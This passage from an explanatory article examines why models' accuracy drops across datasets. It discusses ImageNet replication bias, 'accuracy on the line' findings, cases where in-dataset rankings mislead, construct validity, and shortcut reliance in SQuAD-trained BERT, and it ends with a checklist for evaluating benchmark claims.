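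At least ten workers judged each photo. A photo's selection frequency is the share of workers who picked it, a rough measure of how clearly it shows the object. The workers also judged a sample of the original photos. For each class, Recht and colleagues drew ten new photos with about the same spread of selection frequencies as the originals, then removed labelling errors by hand.

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the 10,000 new photos. The best model went from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much older network, from 56.5% to 44.0%. The order of the models hardly changed, and a straight line described the results well:

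new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points.

Chance can't explain the drop, because the margin of error with 10,000 photos is at most about 1 point. The slope of 1.11 is evidence against overfitting, which was a more serious possibility because researchers had been tuning models on the original test set for years. Later models had more opportunity to overfit, so overfitting should have made them gain less on the new photos than on the old ones, but a slope above 1 means that they gained slightly more.

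The remaining explanation was a difference between the photos. Recht and colleagues drew two more test sets from the same pool of candidates. When they used only photos with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, average accuracy was 3.2 points lower than on the original test set. When they used the ten most frequently selected photos in each class, it was 2.1 points higher. Including the earlier test set, the rule for choosing among correctly labelled photos could change the average score by 14 points.

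### How noisy ratings made the new photos harder

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to the way Recht and colleagues had matched the photos. Ten workers give only a noisy estimate of a photo's true selection frequency. The original photos had already passed ImageNet's quality filter, while the new candidates included many unclear ones. Among photos picked by seven out of ten workers, the new candidates were therefore more likely than the originals to be unclear photos rated too high by chance.

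Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching a pile of trick coins, which always land heads, with a pile of fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps only the fair coins that land heads every time, about one in 1,024. These fair coins now have the same record as the trick coins, but only about half of them will land heads on the next flip.

A simple model gives the size of the effect. If n workers judge each photo, the new set's selection frequencies are distributed as

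n/(n + α + β) × (original photos) + (α + β)/(n + α + β) × (unfiltered candidates),

where α and β describe the spread of selection frequencies among the candidates. With n = 10 and α = β = 2, the values in one of the paper's illustrations, 29% of the new set would look like the unfiltered candidates. More workers would reduce this share, but no finite number would remove it.

Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 workers judge each photo. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original photos and 80.7% for the new ones, although the first round of ratings had given the new photos a slightly higher average. After correcting for this difference, they estimated that 3.6 (±1.5) points of the 11.7-point average drop remained. The figure depends on their statistical model, and two simpler corrections left 5.7 and 4.6 points. Recht and colleagues' ratings also support the explanation, since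 matching with five workers per photo instead of ten widened the drop from 12 points to 14.

The correction also weakens the argument against overfitting. The slope falls to 1.01, with a margin of 0.09, so it is no longer clear that later models gain more on the new photos. This result is consistent with overfitting that lowered every model's score by the same few points, a possibility Recht and colleagues had acknowledged for their own result.

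Anyone who builds a new version of a benchmark can avoid this mistake by having two different groups of people rate the examples. They can use the first group's ratings to choose examples and the second group's to check that those examples really match the original benchmark.

### Why the ranking held

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how scores can fall without changing the ranking. Suppose that each classifier j has a single skill level sⱼ, and that the difficulty of the photos follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². If the chance of a correct answer rises with skill minus difficulty along the normal curve, the classifier's accuracy is

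accuracy = Φ((sⱼ − μ) / √(σ² + 1)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

If σ = 1, two classifiers with skills of 1.2 and 0.8 score 80% and 71% on photos with an average difficulty of 0. If the average difficulty rises to 0.5, they score 69% and 58%. Both scores fall by more than 10 points, but the more skilled classifier still scores higher.

In this model, every photo tests the same skill. But if one classifier is better at recognising boats and the other at recognising water, their ranking can change between datasets, because these skills may count differently towards the two datasets' scores.

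### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for the same pattern in more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on its source dataset against its accuracy on a target, after stretching both axes with the inverse of Φ. These are some of their results, where an R² of 1 means that every model lies exactly on a line:

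| Source | Target | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small images in ten classes) | CIFAR-10.2, a rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, with the same classes but images from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| ImageNet | Recht and colleagues' new photos | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | Later years, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam (animal photos), pretrained models | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
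| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

Changing a model's size, training time or amount of source data moved it along the line relating source accuracy to target accuracy, but not off it. This is a good argument for ranking models by their in-dataset scores. If target accuracy rises steadily with source accuracy, the best model on the source is also the best on the target, and it can be found without labelling target examples. Miller and colleagues make this argument only for datasets and models where the linear relationship holds.

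Even with a very good fit, a small lead on one test set may not hold on another. If the models' target scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, an R² of 0.996 still leaves a typical error of about 0.6 points. In Recht and colleagues' results, the models that came first and fourth on the original photos were 0.4 points apart, but both scored 72.2% on the new photos.

The line also gives new training methods a fairer test. A method that raises both scores may have produced a better model that still lies on the line for ordinary training. To show that the method improves transfer in particular, its developers need a model that lies above that line.

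### When the best in-dataset score picks the wrong model

Miller and colleagues also found clear exceptions. In Camelyon17, a model has to decide whether a small image of tissue contains a tumour, and it is tested on images from a hospital that is not in the training data. Models that scored 95% on the source data scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on images from the new hospital. Averaging each model's scores over ten training runs did not remove the variation.

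Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found that a higher source score on Camelyon17 could come with a lower target score. They retrained only the last layer of ten networks, for one to ten passes through the data. In nearly all the networks, further passes slightly raised accuracy on the source hospitals and lowered it on the new one. The pattern became much clearer when they also trained sets of models with a penalty for relying on the same features.

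The choice of models can hide this trade-off. When Teney and colleagues plotted all ten networks together and kept only the versions trained for ten passes, the downward trend disappeared. Developers would not normally consider models trained with the penalty, so the problem may matter less often in practice than results from those models suggest. But ordinary methods also produced a trade-off on other data, including Waterbirds, where the background is a misleading clue to the kind of bird. Someone who stopped training at the highest source score would often have missed the best model for the target.

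Plotting the scores of several models on both datasets shows whether the source ranking is useful:

| Pattern across models | Likely reason | Value of the source ranking for the target |
|---|---|---|
| Target scores rise with source scores | The datasets differ only mildly | Useful, except for small leads |
| Source scores are similar, but target scores vary widely | Several features work on the source, and only some carry over | Almost none |
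| Every target score is low | The datasets are too different for anything to transfer | None |
| Target scores fall as source scores rise | The source rewards a feature that misleads on the target | It favours the wrong models |

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can make the correlation between source and target accuracy negative. A top score on the source dataset is therefore less trustworthy when many of that dataset's labels are wrong.

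Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that accuracy on the source and target datasets often follows a straight line because shortcuts in popular target datasets don't change in ways that make them harmful. If cows stand on grass in both datasets, using grass to recognise cows improves a model's accuracy on both. On this view, the many straight lines reflect the benchmarks researchers chose and don't show that shortcuts are rarely harmful.

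An overall score can also hide groups of target examples on which models with higher source accuracy do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard target datasets for such groups and found some that contained more than half of the target examples. According to MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics*, they set aside the examples that models most often got wrong, so that difficult examples would not be mistaken for evidence of a shortcut. A search like this can also find groups by chance, so anyone who repeats it should check the result on models that were not part of the search.

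An invented example shows how the average can mislead. Model X scores 90% on the source and model Y scores 85%. On target pictures with familiar backgrounds, X scores 85% and Y scores 75%, but on those with misleading backgrounds, X scores 40% and Y scores 50%. If 30% of the target pictures have misleading backgrounds, X scores higher overall, at 71.5% to Y's 67.5%. Y is the better choice for anyone if more than half of their own pictures have misleading backgrounds.

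In-dataset rankings are most useful for comparing similar models with a clear gap between them. They are riskier to rely on when one model has had extra pretraining. On iWildCam, the trend relating in-distribution to out-of-distribution accuracy was different for pretrained models than for those trained from scratch. In Kutlusan and Li's study of breast scans, testing on data from other institutions reversed the ranking.

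### Can a first-ranked method become one of the worst?

Torralba and Efros wrote that the average drop in their car matrix would take a method from first in the PASCAL competition to one of the worst. This compares one method's score after the drop with its rivals' scores before it, but rivals' scores can drop too. The model that ranked first on the original ImageNet photos scored 72.2% on the new photos and came third. Comparing that score with the other models' original scores would put it behind VGG-19, which ranked 43rd on the original photos with 74.2% but scored 61.9% on the new ones.

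The car matrix can't show how rankings change, because Torralba and Efros trained the same kind of classifier on every dataset. Their remark applies when a model trained on another dataset is compared with models trained on PASCAL. Camelyon17 also shows that a method can fall in the rankings even when every model is trained on the same source data, since models that tie at 95% on the source can be 45 points apart on the target.

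The method that ranks first on a benchmark may not be much better than its closest competitors, even on that benchmark. Torralba and Efros mention a statistical test that found no significant difference among the top eight methods in the 2010 PASCAL competition. They suggest using scores as a sanity check on new methods rather than as a contest.

Unequal testing can also make the wrong method rank first, as weak baselines may have done in domain generalisation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. A ranking therefore compares each method together with its rule, and a different rule may change the order.

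### When a low score counts against an ability

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the ability people take it to measure. If a boat detector relies on water, a score of 95% can be an accurate estimate of its performance on more pictures of the same kind and still be poor evidence that it recognises boats.

A low cross-dataset score counts against a claimed ability only if both the source and target datasets measure that ability. A low score on a target that measures something else is irrelevant to the claim. If the source measures something else, the high score on it never supported the claim, so the low score doesn't overturn anything.

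Torralba and Efros give the example of a dataset that defines a car as the rear view of a racing car. No reasonable algorithm could learn from it that a family saloon seen from the side is also a car. A low score on ordinary cars would show that the training data was too narrow to support the claim that the model detects cars, but not that the algorithm was bad at learning.

Datasets can also share a task name without measuring the same thing. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (Cioppa, Blua and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers use "building damage assessment" for several different tasks. Some models decide whether an image contains a damaged building, others label every pixel, and others find each building and grade its damage. Even two schemes with four grades differ, because one includes "possibly damaged" and the other divides damage into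 minor and major. "Possibly damaged" describes the annotator's uncertainty rather than the state of the building, so a model that confuses it with "minor damage" may still be good at detecting damage.

A score close to the ceiling set by conflicting labels is not evidence against the ability either.

Researchers in educational testing expect evidence that a score generalises before they interpret it. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Limited Structural Reliability in Public Educational Prediction Benchmarks*, applied this principle to seven datasets. In one, a linear model predicted students' final grades with an R² of 0.242 when the training data included students from both schools. When they tested it on a school left out of the training data, R² averaged −0.097, which is worse than guessing the average grade. Both schools recorded the same kind of grade, so this result is good evidence against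 claiming that the model predicts grades in general.

Another of Ma and Zhang's low scores came from a technical error. A model that predicted students' engagement had an R² of −2.03 on school subjects left out of training. The data had a separate column for each subject, and the column for a left-out subject was always zero during training, so the model could not learn how to use it. After they removed these columns, R² rose to 0.484. Surprisingly low scores therefore need the same checks as surprisingly high ones.

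### A second benchmark is not the real world either

One objection is that a cross-dataset drop shows only that two artificial collections differ. Torralba and Efros accept that no dataset can stand in for the world. They point out that measuring a dataset's bias properly would require comparing it with the real visual world, which researchers could do only by collecting another dataset that could also be biased.

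A second benchmark can refute a broad claim about a model even if it covers only some of the cases in the claim. If a developer says that a model detects cars in ordinary photos, a low score on any collection of ordinary, correctly labelled photos counts against the claim. A high score is weaker evidence for the claim because it leaves other kinds of photo untested. It is weaker still if the second dataset comes from the same source as the first, since the same shortcuts may work on both.

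For a particular use, the best second dataset is a random sample from that use. A hospital could label 200 randomly chosen X-rays from the past year. If the model gets 80% of them right, the 95% margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points. The sample only needs to represent that hospital. The estimate will hold for future patients as long as the hospital's patients, machines and labelling rules stay much the same.

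### From a reported score to a defensible sentence

SQuAD 2.0 asks questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia, and models have to copy out the answer or recognise that the paragraph doesn't contain one. By 2020, the best models had beaten the human baseline. Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, tested whether such scores show reading comprehension. They trained a version of BERT on SQuAD and tested it on four other datasets. They also trained the same kind of model on each of those datasets. The scores are F1, which gives partial credit for partly correct answers:

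| Test dataset | Source of the questions | Trained on SQuAD | Trained on the test dataset's own training set | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | Workers who had the paragraph in front of them | 75.6 | 75.6 | – |
| Natural Questions | Google searches | 48.7 | 73.5 | 24.8 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia enthusiasts | 46.7 | 58.7 | 12.0 |
| NewsQA | Workers who saw only a headline and summary | 41.1 | 60.1 | 19.0 |
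| QuAC | Conversations between two workers | 20.2 | 33.3 | 13.1 |

The score of 75.6 supports a claim about how well the model would do on more SQuAD questions. The test set has 11,873 questions, so the margin of error would be less than a point if they were independent. Many of them are about the same paragraph, though, so they aren't fully independent and the real margin is somewhat wider.

The model's score on its own benchmark doesn't support a claim about other questions, since its average on the four other datasets is 36 points lower, at 39.2. The gap is about half as large when the comparison is with models trained and tested on each of those datasets, which average 56.4. The results don't show whether BERT is better than other models, because Sen and Saffari tested no others.

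QuAC is poor evidence against the claim about reading comprehension. Its questions often depend on earlier parts of a conversation, which Sen and Saffari left out, so even a good reader would struggle with some of them. The other three datasets are closer to what people mean by reading comprehension, and the model scores 12 to 25 points lower on them than models trained for each one.

Sen and Saffari also altered the SQuAD test. With the questions removed, the model still scored 49.5. A model that always declined to answer would score about 50, because about half of the test questions have no answer in the paragraph. When Sen and Saffari shuffled the sentences in each paragraph, the score fell only to 70.5. Most questions therefore don't require the model to follow a paragraph's structure, though finding an answer within one sentence still takes some reading.

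Word overlap is better evidence of a shortcut. Across the five datasets, more models found the right answer when the question shared more words with the text. When a question had no answer, high overlap made the models more likely to give one anyway. We would expect both results if the models were partly matching words.

A defensible summary would be:

A BERT model trained on SQuAD 2.0 scores 75.6 F1 on held-out SQuAD questions but 41 to 49 on three other reading datasets. Models trained on those datasets score 12 to 25 points higher on them. The SQuAD-trained model appears to rely partly on word overlap, so its SQuAD score is not good evidence of general reading comprehension.

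To claim more, its developers would need good scores on questions with little word overlap, both in SQuAD and in the other datasets.

### A checklist for reading a paper's claim

1. Decide which of the four claims the paper makes. The abstract may make a broader one than the results section.
2. Find out whether the researchers held out only new examples, or whole people or hospitals.
3. For a claim about performance elsewhere, look for the score on every target dataset, along with both baselines and the score of a constant guess.
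4. For a claim that one method is better, check that the rivals had the same data and tuning budget, and that the lead is larger than the noise.
5. If the paper ranks methods only on their source dataset, look for evidence that source and target scores rise together for models of this kind.
6. For a claim about an ability, read some examples from each dataset and ask whether someone without the ability could answer them. Then look for tests of the most likely shortcuts.
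7. If a score drops on a new dataset, check whether the examples are harder, the labels follow different rules, or the researchers matched the datasets using noisy ratings.
8. Rewrite the claim so that it names the training data, the test data, the metric and the score. If the result is much weaker than the abstract, rely on the rewritten version.
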